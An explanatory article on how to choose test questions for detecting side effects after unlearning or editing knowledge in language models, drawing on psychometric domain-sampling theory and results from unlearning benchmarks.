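# Choosing what to check for side effects after removing a capability from a model

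## Removing a capability and checking what else changed

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge or behavior from a trained AI model. Knowledge editing, a related technique, replaces one fact in a model with another. Both should leave everything else in the model unchanged, and developers check this by asking the altered model questions about other subjects. Because a language model will answer questions on almost any subject, the check can cover only a small part of what might have changed.

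A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no separate entry for a single fact that someone could look up and delete. The cleanest way to remove something would be to train a new model on data without it, but this is computationally infeasible for large models, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Unlearning instead changes the existing model's weights through a further round of training, which takes less computation.

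Developers may want to remove a capability for several reasons. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) mentions personal data, copyrighted text and harmful content, all of which models can memorize and repeat. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* deals with knowledge that can be used for good or harm. Virology, for example, can help a researcher make a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. A developer who removes virology from a model will usually want to keep its knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

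The *target* is the knowledge or behavior the developer wants to remove, and the *forget set* is the examples used to remove it. A *neighbor* is a question or behavior outside the target but close to it in some stated respect, such as meaning, wording or form. A *side effect* is a change in behavior that should have stayed the same. Checking whether the target is really gone is a separate, hard problem. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study in which apparent forgetting looked different when researchers changed the questions.

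### How unlearning and editing work

Ordinary training makes the right answer more likely. *Gradient ascent* on the forget set does the reverse, shifting the weights at each step in the direction that makes the forget-set answers less likely. Used alone it often hurts knowledge outside the forget set, as Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, and so most methods add a second term to hold other behavior in place. In the general form that Bushipaka and colleagues give, unlearning looks for the weights that minimize

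−L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

Here L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the answers in a set of examples. Because of the minus sign, larger errors on the forget set lower the total. The second term raises the total when the model makes larger errors on examples whose answers should be kept, and λ sets how much that term counts.

Errors on the forget set can grow without limit, so the first term has no lower bound and training can diverge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) gives this weakness as the motive for *negative preference optimization* (NPO). NPO treats the forget-set answers as responses to avoid and lowers their probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes this effect as weakening as an answer becomes less likely. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the model's internal activations,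 the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It steers them toward a random direction on forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values on other text. Other methods, which *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) classes as rejection-based, train the model to refuse questions about the target.

Editing has a narrower aim, which is to change a particular fact. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that places Watts Humphrey at the Illinois Institute of Technology and should place him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after the edit. Researchers judge such an edit on efficacy (whether the new fact took hold) and on *specificity* or *locality* (whether untargeted behavior stayed the same). Many editing methods find the layer that matters most for the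 fact, then add a correction, Δ, to a table of weights W in that layer.

### Why other answers move too

The correction Δ makes it easy to see where side effects come from. The layer receives a list of numbers k that stands for the text so far, and multiplies it by W. After the edit it multiplies by W + Δ. The same weights handle every other text as well, so a text with a different list k′ now gets an output that has moved by Δk′. Take the simplest case, one edited fact whose output has to move by an amount r. With the smallest correction that achieves this, the output for the other text moves by

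Δk′ = r × (k·k′) / (k·k)

where k·k′ is the dot product, which grows as the two lists point more nearly the same way. To put invented numbers on it: if the lists have the same magnitude and the fraction comes to 0.8, the untargeted text receives 80 percent of the shift intended for the target, and if it comes to 0.05, the text receives 5 percent. A shift in one layer need not change the final answer, because later layers may absorb it. But only a text with no overlap at all escapes the shift.

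Editing methods therefore add a penalty on Δk′ for a collection of other texts. According to Liu and colleagues, these texts usually come from a background corpus such as Wikipedia. The penalty protects those texts and, to some degree, whatever resembles them.

Unlearning changes weights over many steps, and no formula that short describes it. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) connects concern about side effects to catastrophic interference, a term from 1989 neural network research for new learning disrupting old learning that shares the same weights. The paper reports that, within the forget set, facts with the most connections to other facts were the least likely to remain after unlearning with a method based on gradient ascent.

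*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) provides better evidence on untargeted knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, varying how much internal structure biology shared with other subjects, then removed biology from each model by three methods. Under both RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the models with the most separate biology lost about a quarter as much on distant subjects as the most entangled model did at the same level of forgetting. RMU did little damage to those subjects in any of the models. Under the third method, the gap was only 1.3-fold and the error margins overlapped. Performance fell more on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the unlearning methods never trained on, than on distant subjects. Wybitul and colleagues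 acknowledge that the training procedure that separated biology may also have changed other properties of the models, so shared structure may not be the only cause of the damage.

A developer can try from the start to keep risky capabilities separate from the rest of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models in which knowledge of virology and other risky subjects collects in removable groups of neurons. With a group deleted, a model predicted general text about as well as one trained on everything, but Anthropic points out that the researchers did not test real tasks. Anthropic also leaves open whether some dangerous capabilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them, so developers still have to decide what to check after a removal.

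### The retain set and the preservation set

The second term in the unlearning formula is computed on a set of examples called the *retain set*. The model trains on these examples during removal to keep its behavior on them stable. The *preservation set* consists of questions that a tester asks afterward to check whether untargeted behavior changed.

Papers often use "retain" for both the data used in training to preserve a model's other capabilities and the data used to test them afterward. The habit probably comes from the formal statement of the problem, which divides the original training data into a forget set and a retain set containing everything else. Nobody can train on everything else a second time, or test it all. Bushipaka and colleagues explain that researchers instead use sets of neighbors and general-knowledge tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic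 and professional subjects. These substitutes are all called "retain", whether they are used for training or testing. Peleg and colleagues separate them into retain-train and retain-eval sets, which share no questions.

Their results show that testing a model only on its retain set can hide a loss of knowledge about nearby subjects. They removed knowledge of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The retain set covered five nearby subjects, such as the Apollo 1 fire and the Chernobyl accident. After removal with NPO, the model's score on the retain-set questions rose from 27.7 to 76.5 percent because it had learned the answers during training. On fresh questions about the same five subjects, its score fell from 36.0 to 20.8 percent.

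### Four questions about Challenger

The same case, from Peleg and colleagues' SUITE benchmark, can show what a single preservation question is able to detect. The target is knowledge of the shuttle disaster, and the forget set includes questions such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart (73). Suppose a developer has removed this knowledge and now asks the model about four other things.

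After removing a model's knowledge of the Challenger disaster, one question to check is what year the shuttle first flew (1983). That fact has nothing to do with the accident, so a newly wrong answer suggests that the removal also affected knowledge of the shuttle itself. Another question, about the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, tests whether the forgetting has spread to similar events.

Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean, shares a word with the target and almost nothing else. If the model can no longer give its depth, the name itself may be causing the failure. Peleg and colleagues saw this in their tests of the RMU model, which failed wherever the capitalized word "Challenger" appeared but handled the lowercase "challenger" normally. The last check is the year of Julius Caesar's assassination, which has no evident link to the target in subject or vocabulary, so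 an error there would point to general damage.

Results for these four can differ in practice. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly before and after removal, for groups of questions corresponding to the four. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term added. JensUn trains the model toward a refusal on the forget set and toward its original outputs on the retain set.

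| Questions about | Before | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The Columbia disaster and four other nearby subjects | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 | 36.0 |
| Words from the forget set in unrelated contexts | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |

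With JensUn, the model could answer 11 of the 25 questions about the shuttle before removal and none afterward, while its general knowledge score rose from 86 to 88 percent and its score on the Columbia group did not change. A developer who asked only about Caesar and Columbia would have seen nothing wrong. The training data partly explains the loss, because in these runs the name "Challenger" appeared in the forget set but not in the retain set. A developer could fix this, but only after finding it through a test.

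Asking about the right kind of neighbor doesn't guarantee that a tester will find the damage. Under RMU, the score on familiar words in unrelated contexts fell from 70 to 56 percent, so the model could still answer up to four in five of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A tester who asked only one of them, such as the one about Challenger Deep, might well conclude that the removal had done no harm there.

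A pass on all four questions would show that the model still gives those four answers. It would not show that the model can name the crew of the shuttle's first flight or give the cause of the Columbia accident, and it would have no bearing on whether the model can still write a working program. The *domain* of the test, which is the set of all questions a tester could properly have asked, contains many thousands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the domain has 10,000 questions and the removal has spoiled 1,000 of them. Four questions drawn at random would all pass about 66 percent of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). Even that calculation does not apply to these four questions, because somebody chose them to illustrate four kinds of neighbor.

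Anyone who builds a preservation set therefore has to decide which neighbors to test and how many questions to ask about each. The total number of questions is limited, so each one about ocean trenches leaves one fewer for space shuttles.

Both matter to a developer about to release a model. Anthropic has reported that harmful content can be hard to remove fully with existing unlearning methods without impairing other capabilities, so the developer has to trade more complete removal against preserving those capabilities. A company that has removed virology from a model and plans to offer it to hospitals needs to know whether the model still answers correctly about immunology and infection control. An unchanged score on a general exam is weak evidence of that, given the results on the shuttle questions. If the company tests too few of the relevant neighboring subjects, it may release a model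 that misleads doctors. It may also abandon a useful removal because the model happened to get two or three badly chosen questions wrong.

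## Treating test questions as a sample from a domain

A vocabulary test might use fifty words to estimate the size of a pupil's whole vocabulary. *Domain sampling* theory, from psychometrics (the study of psychological and educational measurement), describes this practice in statistical terms. Chatterji (2025), in *User-Centered Assessment Design*, credits the theory to Robert Tryon's 1957 work, among other sources. In this theory, a test is a sample of all the items that could have been used, where an *item* is one question together with its scoring rule. Because the test leaves out most of these items, every score carries some error from the choice of which to include.

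Lee Cronbach and colleagues extended the idea in *generalizability theory*, which also covers the choice of examiner, occasion and other conditions. In a 1972 book quoted in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), they reasoned that someone who makes a decision from a test score almost never cares about the answers to those particular questions, and that other questions would have served as well. The ideal basis for the decision would be the test taker's average over every acceptable observation, which Cronbach and colleagues called the universe score. When only the questions vary, this is the *domain score*, the average result over the whole domain. The test score is an estimate of it.

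A test score can be judged accurate only as an estimate for a stated domain. Suppose a developer removes virology knowledge from a model and then asks it a hundred questions from medical licensing exams. The score could be a good estimate of how much of the medicine covered by those exams the model has kept, but a poor estimate of how well it would answer questions from nurses in a particular hospital.

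### The domain score and its weights

For a preservation test, the quantity of interest is a loss. Let δ(q) be the original model's score on item q minus the changed model's score on the same item. With right-or-wrong scoring, δ(q) is 1 if the model has lost the answer, 0 if nothing changed and −1 if the model now gets right what it used to get wrong. Let w(q) be the weight that item q deserves, with all the weights adding up to 1. The domain score is then

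D = Σ w(q) · δ(q)

where the sum runs over every item in the domain.

A tester can estimate D by drawing items at random. If each draw picks item q with probability w(q), the plain average of the losses on the drawn items is an unbiased estimate of D: over many repetitions of the draw, the averages would center on D. Now suppose the items come into the test with some other probabilities, p(q). The average then centers on the wrong number, and misses D by

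Σ [p(q) − w(q)] · δ(q)

A larger test does not shrink this gap. The gap disappears if the probabilities match the weights, or if the removal did the same damage everywhere. Testers can also correct for it if they know p(q), which they don't when they have simply written down some questions.

The choice of weights can decide the result. Take a hospital's model after the removal of virology, with invented numbers throughout. Questions about immunology and infection control make up 2 percent of what the staff ask, and there the removal has cost 30 percentage points. The other 98 percent falls into three strata (parts of the domain that the tester samples and reports separately), each with a loss of half a point. Weighted by use, the mean loss is

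0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1.09 points

If the four strata count equally, it is

(30 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 7.9 points

The model and its answers are the same in both calculations. The hospital might also decide that a wrong answer about infection control is ten times as bad as any other. If it multiplies that stratum's weight by ten and rescales the weights to add up to 1, the mean loss is 5.5 points.

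Even with real results, changing the weights can turn an average loss into a gain. In Peleg and colleagues' test of JensUn, the losses on the four groups of questions were 44, 0, 6 and −2 points, where the −2 is a gain on general knowledge. With equal weights, the average loss is 12 points. If general knowledge instead got 97 percent of the weight and the other groups 1 percent each, an invented split, the average would be a gain of 1.4 points.

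The right weights depend on the claim the developer wants to make. Weighting by use is sensible for predicting how often customers will notice a difference, while weighting by harm is better for deciding whether a release is safe. A benchmark that reports a plain average over its questions weights each subject by the number of questions it happens to include, which is unlikely to match either use or harm. Reporting each stratum separately avoids some of the difficulty, since a 30-point loss in infection control is then visible whatever weight it gets, but someone still has to choose the strata.

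### The objection that nobody draws the items

All of this assumes that someone drew the items from a domain, but in most testing someone wrote them. In a 1965 passage that Shavelson and Webb quote, the psychologist Jane Loevinger complained that theories that assume random sampling of items misrepresent the actual case, which is "almost invariably expert selection rather than random sampling." She thought a deeper problem was that speaking of a population implies that one could in principle catalog or index its members, even if nobody ever finishes the catalog. Without an index there is nothing to draw from at random, and no index exists of all the questions close to virology.

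McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, is a more sympathetic critic. He argues that much of test theory makes little sense without the idea of an item domain, so his doubts deserve particular attention. He says that writing items is unlike picking people at random from a defined population. He conjectures that authors commonly write their best items first. If so, later items will be poorer, belong less clearly to the domain and start to form separate groups.

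This could easily happen with a preservation set. Someone writing questions about the space shuttle will probably start with the year of its first flight and the names of the orbiters, and might not get to the adhesive behind the heat-shield tiles until around question forty. A set of thirty questions would then contain only famous facts. If a removal damages famous and obscure facts to different degrees, the average over those thirty questions will be wrong for the domain, and the author can't tell from the answers how wrong it is or in which direction.

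McDonald also doubts that every test draws on a large domain. His example is a test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies, for which no one can write a tenth item. Haydn's 104 symphonies might be enough to treat as a virtually infinite domain, and vocabulary and arithmetic come close to being infinite. Domains of questions about the space shuttle also vary in size. Five orbiters flew in space and made 135 flights, while the questions one could ask about how the vehicle worked have no obvious end.

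A small domain is easier to test because the tester can ask every question in it, which leaves no sampling error. An unclear rule for what belongs in the domain is a much worse problem. McDonald proposes a weak test for this, which is whether the author, given the items so far, can see how to write one more of the same kind. If the domain is "subjects near the Challenger disaster", the loss of Columbia belongs, and so presumably does the Apollo 1 fire. Peleg and colleagues included Chernobyl, a technological disaster of the same year. It is less clear whether a bridge collapse or the 1986 World Cup belongs. At some point the author can still write questions but can no longer say whether they are of the same kind. If there is no answer, a standard error attached to the test result describes uncertainty about a domain score that is undefined. McDonald concludes that a test builder must first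 ask whether a domain exists at all, and must be ready to find that it doesn't.

### Rules, lists and exchangeable items

One way to meet Loevinger's demand for an index is to write a rule that generates the items. According to Foster and Palmer's annotated bibliography, *Randomly Parallel Tests*, H. G. Osburn proposed this in 1968 under the name "universe-defined" tests. The rule, called an *item form*, is a template with slots. For example, "In what year did shuttle flight ___ take off?", together with a list of the flights, is an item form with 135 items. An item belongs to the domain if the rule can produce it, and a computer can draw items from the rule at random.

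Wells Hively and two colleagues tried the method in the same year on trainees in the Job Corps, a US government program of education and work experience. They divided arithmetic into classes of problem, wrote item forms for each class and built each trainee's test by drawing one random item from each form. Foster and Palmer call the findings mixed. The tests were highly reliable, but there were concerns about how well the scores generalized to the domains. Arithmetic ought to be the easiest case, so this is a little discouraging. Testing knowledge of the world is harder still because a template covers only questions that fit it, so a model could keep all 135 dates and lose the ability to explain how the shuttle landed.

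The other way is to assemble a large pool first and draw from that. Foster and Palmer describe a 1974 course whose instructor had about 500 items from a textbook publisher, roughly 50 per chapter, and gave every student a different final exam with five random items from each chapter. The psychometrician Frederic Lord suggested in 1977 that a pool should hold 10 to 40 times as many items as a single test. By that standard, a preservation set of 200 questions needs a pool of 2,000 to 8,000. The pool is a *sampling frame*, the list from which the tester draws, and it makes p(q) known. The pool itself may still not represent anything larger, since the textbook publisher's writers also wrote their best items first.

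Foster and Palmer believe that technology has removed the obstacles that kept these methods out of use, since computers can now generate good items in almost unlimited numbers. They work for Caveon, a company that sells tests of this kind, but they are surely right that generating items is now practical. A language model can write 8,000 questions about medicine in an afternoon. Writing more questions doesn't ensure that they cover what a hospital needs, because someone still has to decide which questions belong in the domain.

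Shavelson and Webb argue that test items can sometimes be treated as a random sample even if nobody sampled them. They borrow the concept of *exchangeability* from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Roughly, a tester may treat items as a random sample if the items left out could have replaced those included, so that knowing which item is which would not change anyone's expectations about the results. On this view, the tester can do this without a catalog of items. They conclude that, at best, conditions one may treat as random "abound".

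Exchangeability seems too generous an assumption for side effects. The questions about the depth of Challenger Deep and about Columbia are not exchangeable, because anyone who has seen the RMU results expects the model to fail more often on the first kind. Exchangeability is far more plausible within a narrow stratum, such as questions that contain the word "Challenger" in an unrelated sense. A tester can also roughly test it there by having a second person write questions independently from the same description. If the model's loss differs between the two sets by more than chance would explain, either the items were not exchangeable or the description was too vague to define a stratum.

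Michael Kane and Robert Brennan dealt with the problem by stating their assumptions. In a 1977 paper on mastery tests, as Foster and Palmer report, they required a universe of items that was large compared with the test and so well defined "that we may reasonably consider drawing random samples from it". If the test items resemble a random draw from this universe, the test score estimates the universe score with a stated amount of error. A reader who doubts that condition knows exactly what to dispute. Most preservation sets could easily be described this way, and doing so would often show that the condition is hard to believe.

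The replies support a narrower claim than a developer would like to make. A developer can have sound statistical grounds for saying that the model lost 3 points over the items this procedure can produce. To say that it lost 3 points of its medical knowledge, the developer would also need to argue that the procedure covers medical knowledge in the right proportions. This is a question of content validity (how well a test's items belong to its domain and cover it).

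### How the US military chose which tasks to test

The US armed services had to settle these questions when they set out in the 1980s to measure how well their personnel did their jobs. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) reports on the project. A military job could contain up to 800 tasks, but a hands-on test, in which people carried out tasks in front of an examiner, lasted six to eight hours and could cover only 15 to 30.

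The Navy's test for radio operators shows how the selection worked. Staff compiled a list of 124 tasks from training documents, earlier job analyses, expert judgment and observation of the work. Sixteen experts then sorted cards, one for each task, into piles of similar content, and a statistical analysis of the piles gave four categories. These were preparing and processing messages (69 tasks), setting up equipment (23), maintaining equipment (21) and handling secure messages (11). The Navy also surveyed operators and supervisors on how important each task was for the mission, how often people performed it, how complicated it was and how often they got it wrong. The researchers chose the most critical tasks, taking the four categories into account. Experts reviewed the selection and replaced four tasks with ones they thought more appropriate.

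Supporters of this selection by judgment gave several reasons for it. The test had room for so few tasks that a random draw might leave out an essential one. Some tasks were too dangerous or expensive to leave their selection to chance. Congress was watching, and a test that didn't look like the job might be abandoned. The project was also meant to find out whether the military's entrance exam predicted performance, and tasks of moderate difficulty would spread out people's scores, making a correlation easier to see.

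Supporters of random sampling answered that only a random draw allows statements about the whole job with a known margin of error. They worried that experts might pick tasks they had supervised most recently or tasks that fit their own idea of the job. Some evidence supported this worry, since expert panels in the Army and the Navy disagreed substantially about which tasks were important.

The National Research Council's committee favored random sampling within strata defined by experts. Its reason was partly scientific, but it also wanted scores that measured how competent a person was, whereas the services mostly wanted to compare people with one another. Only the Marine Corps adopted random sampling, while the other services continued to rely on judgment.

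The committee therefore asked how far the radio operators' test differed from what a random draw would have given. For any feature of the tasks, such as importance, it took the average over the test, subtracted the average over all 124 tasks and divided by the standard error, the typical distance between the average of a random sample and the average of the whole. A result beyond 2 in either direction would be rare under random sampling. (The committee's account of the selection mentions 15 tasks, but this calculation uses 22.)

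| Feature of the tasks | All 124 tasks | Tasks on the test | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who had performed the task (%) | 36.19 | 59.68 | 5.06 |
| Rated frequency | 3.00 | 3.53 | 3.12 |
| Rated importance | 3.42 | 3.54 | 1.00 |
| How often people get it wrong | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| How complicated it is | 1.80 | 1.71 | −1.50 |

The experts' choice of tasks looks like a random sample in terms of importance and errors, but plainly not in terms of how common the tasks were. Allowing for the four content categories brought the top figure down to 3.25, which is still well outside the range. The National Research Council suggests that common tasks come to mind easily and so feel representative. It adds that the designers may have intended this for a test meant to look like the job.

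The same arithmetic would work on a preservation set if there is a larger pool to compare it with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original model answers half of a 10,000-question pool correctly and 80 percent of a 100-question set that an expert has chosen from it. The standard error is 5 points, so the set's score is 6 standard errors above the pool's. The expert has chosen questions that are much easier for this model than the pool as a whole. This distorts the estimate of the loss if accuracy falls by a different amount on easy questions than on hard ones, so the developer has reason to check whether it does.

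The committee also sketched a compromise. A computer draws many samples and discards the unrepresentative ones. Experts may then reject, say, a tenth of what remains, and a random draw picks one of the rest. This would let the experts avoid an absurd test while leaving the final choice to chance, though the committee admitted that the exact probability statement might be difficult to work out. If the experts choose the final sample themselves, it may not be possible to make a probability statement.

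A good sample of tasks was of limited use if the services had already narrowed the domain to what was convenient. They all dropped tasks with live ammunition, except for one that the Marine Corps kept. The National Research Council gives the example of a grenade-launcher test that covers everything except whether the soldier can hit a target. It asked the services to at least document such cuts and warn people who use the scores about them. A preservation set of only multiple-choice questions has a similar gap if the model's users ask for written explanations and working programs.

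### One model, measured before and after

Test theory was developed for populations of people, and some of it doesn't apply to a single model measured twice. In generalizability theory, a score has several components: an overall average, the person's ability, the difficulty of the questions, and a remainder that includes how hard particular people find particular questions. Difficulty doesn't affect the ranking of people who all took the same test, because it shifts everyone's score equally. But it is a source of error when estimating how much one person knows, since a sample that happens to contain easy questions raises that person's score.

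A preservation test is of the latter sort, because the developer wants to know the size of the loss. But both versions of the model can answer the same questions, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the difficulty they share. If an easy sample of questions gives 90 percent before the removal and 85 after, and a hard sample gives 40 and 35, both show a loss of 5 points. The remaining error comes from losses that differ from question to question. Later, in 1980, Kane and Brennan recommended giving every test taker a different random set of items, because this improves the estimate of a group's average. When comparing two versions of one model, it is better to give both the same items.

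Subtracting scores does not remove every effect of question difficulty, because a question that the original model got wrong cannot show a loss. The 44-point loss on the shuttle questions under JensUn was the largest possible, since the original model scored 44%. Adding questions that the original model could not answer would have made the reported loss smaller, even though the same facts would have been lost.

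The usual reliability coefficients don't apply here, because they compare real differences between people with the total variation in scores, and a single model provides no such differences. McDonald's preferred coefficient, omega, doesn't require the items to be representative of the unwritten ones, but it does require a single attribute to account for what the items have in common. Testers normally check this by looking at how answers vary together across many people. Even if someone gathered enough altered models to try it, the Challenger results make a single attribute look unlikely, since scores on one group of questions can collapse while scores on another stay the same. The standard error of the average loss is still usable, because it needs only a sample of questions.

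Models are also easier to test than radio operators, because they don't tire after eight hours and don't learn from the questions unless someone trains them on them. Job Corps trainees did learn from the test itself. They skipped the lessons, took the test, asked what they had got wrong and took it again. A developer can create the same problem by adding the questions the model failed to the retain set and repeating the removal. The score will rise, as it did on Peleg and colleagues' retain questions, even if the wider knowledge is still missing. To avoid this, a developer with a large sampling frame can draw new questions for each round and ask them of both versions of the model.

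The developer must also decide whose questions to sample. Brennan remarks in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module, that a tester can hardly say which prompts are admissible without some idea of who will answer them. A school grade or an occupation usually supplies that idea. A general-purpose model has neither, and the same altered model may serve both a hospital and a software firm. Each has its own domain of questions and its own weighting of them, so the model has a separate domain score for each. These scores also apply to only one altered model. Repeating the removal from a different random starting point produces a different model, so a claim about the removal method would need a sample of models as well as questions.

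## Deciding which changes count as side effects

A preservation test can count a changed answer as damage only if the answer should have stayed the same. The date of Caesar's assassination clearly should stay the same after the Challenger disaster is removed. The right decision is often unclear for questions closer to the target, and asking more questions doesn't correct a wrong one. Suppose a preservation set has 100 questions, 10 of which actually belong to the target. A removal that erases the target completely and spoils 5 of the other 90 answers will show a loss of 15 percent, when the true loss outside the target is 5.6 percent. *RippleBench* (2025) plots accuracy against distance from the target, but that curve can't show where the intended loss ends and the damage begins.

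### Facts that follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that the usual tests of efficacy and locality overlook facts that should change along with the edited one. If a developer edits a model to say that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain, the model should also name a different league for him. A tester who expected every other fact to stay the same would penalize an edit that also updated the league and reward one that left the model's answers inconsistent.

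The RippleEdits benchmark has six kinds of question. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Four kinds of question cover what should change: whether the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling, what Prince's siblings do for a living, who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are (Prince founded it), and whether the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson". The other two cover what should stay the same, such as his mother's name and Tyka Nelson being his sibling.

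Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 types of relation to decide which facts depend on which. For example, changing a person's mother can change their siblings, aunts and uncles. A program then applied the rules to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Facts about the same subject that did not depend on the edited relation became questions whose answers should stay the same.

Even so, the paper's examples conflict. It lists Prince's mother as a fact that should stay the same when he is given a new sibling, but it also describes a rule that a sibling's mother is one's own mother. Under that rule, adding a sibling could change who Prince's mother is. The rule is also false for many half-siblings. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found all of them sound, but this mainly meant that the answers were of the right type, such as a person for a sibling. The check did not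 test whether the right facts were expected to change.

The results show why a tester needs to keep the two groups apart. The researchers tested GPT-2, an early language model, only on questions it had answered correctly before the edit. After edits by three methods, it correctly answered 34 to 39 percent of questions about other facts that should have stayed the same, and 27 to 39 percent of questions whose answers should have followed logically from the edit. So the edits damaged other facts about the same subject and often failed to update facts that depended on the edited one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to decide automatically which facts an edit should affect.

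### Facts that give the target away

After unlearning, the removed fact can sometimes still be deduced from facts the model retains. For example, if a model loses the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings but retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, the sibling relationship can still be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defined a stricter goal, *deep unlearning*, which requires that the target fact cannot be deduced from the remaining facts using a given set of rules. Meeting this goal means removing some true and harmless facts too.

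Forgetting either who Ron's father is or who Ginny's father is would break the inference, so the model must lose at least one of these facts, but it is not obvious which. Losing both would be unnecessary damage. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose with a *minimum cut*. They search for chains of facts that lead to the target, then pick the set of facts that breaks every chain and has the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up. If the model's confidence were 0.9 for Ron's father and 0.7 for Ginny's (invented numbers), the method would remove Ginny's.

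They tested this on 100 relationships from the novels. Their forgetting score gives a chain full marks if the model now gets any fact in it wrong, and otherwise measures how far confidence in the chain's weakest fact has dropped. They also checked 30 nearby facts per target, and their locality score is the share of answers that stayed the same. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.871 on forgetting and 0.857 on locality after gradient ascent on the targets alone. Including the chosen supporting facts, with the same number of training examples, raised forgetting to 0.926 and lowered locality to 0.745. Including them also raised forgetting and lowered locality with the four other unlearning methods they tried. On a second model, gradient ascent on every supporting fact they had found reduced locality and a reasoning score to zero.

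In the gradient ascent comparison, the model changed about 11 more of every 100 nearby answers. The actual damage may be greater, because the locality questions leave out all the supporting facts, including those the minimum cut was meant to keep. If the model forgot both Ron's father and Ginny's when forgetting one would have been enough, the extra loss would not lower its locality score.

*GONE* (2026) is more cautious and selects facts to preserve from relation types that do not overlap with the removed one. This makes it safer to say that the model's answers about those facts should stay the same, but it leaves out facts of the same type as the target.

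Whether supporting facts should also be removed depends on the reason for the removal. Someone who asks a company to delete their home address will probably want the clues to it removed too, but a publisher who objects to a model reciting a novel has no such interest in removing facts about how the characters are related.

### Knowledge that other documents also contain

A newspaper may demand the removal of an article about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a test for this situation in *DUSK*. They invented 120 professors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and produced five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has another 12 of its own. After training a model on all five, the researchers tried to make it unlearn one. The model should lose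 the facts about that document's own 12 professors but keep those about the 60 shared professors, which the other four documents also contain. For comparison, they trained another model on only those four.

One of DUSK's seven metrics checks whether the model can still reproduce the deleted document's wording. Three measure its knowledge of professors who appear only in that document, in all the documents, or only in the others. Another averages the model's scores on six general benchmarks. The last two test statistically whether the model has seen a text before, one using the deleted document and the other using the rest, and compare the results with those of the retrained model.

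The table gives four of these metrics for nine methods, from a 2025 preprint by Jeung and colleagues. The three knowledge scores measure how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer, out of 100. "Retain" marks an added term for accuracy on the retain set, and "KL" marks a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the deleted document and subtracts the resulting change in weights. TAU first applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorized passages.

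| Model | Only in deleted document | Shared | Only in other documents | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
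| NPO + retain | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| NPO + KL | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

No method came close to the retrained model. Some loss on the other documents was inevitable, because the researchers stopped each method when its score on them first fell below 70. But shared knowledge fell by more points than that under eight of the nine methods, and by about the same amount under RMU. The stopping rule doesn't explain the larger drop, which probably happened because the deleted document contains the shared facts, so the methods train against them directly. A tester who treated everything in that document as the target would have counted this damage as successful forgetting.

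A tester has to know what was in the training data to know what is shared. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can produce the same trained model and still require very different models after the same deletion. For example, a simple learner might store only the smallest number labeled "yes" in its training data, and label any number at least that large "yes". It stores 5 whether its "yes" examples are 5 and 7 or 5 and 20. After the 5 is deleted, the learner trained on 5 and 7 should still label 10 "yes", but the one trained on 5 and 20 should now label it "no". The two learners were identical before the deletion, so a tester who had only the learner could not tell whether a changed answer about 10 was a side effect.

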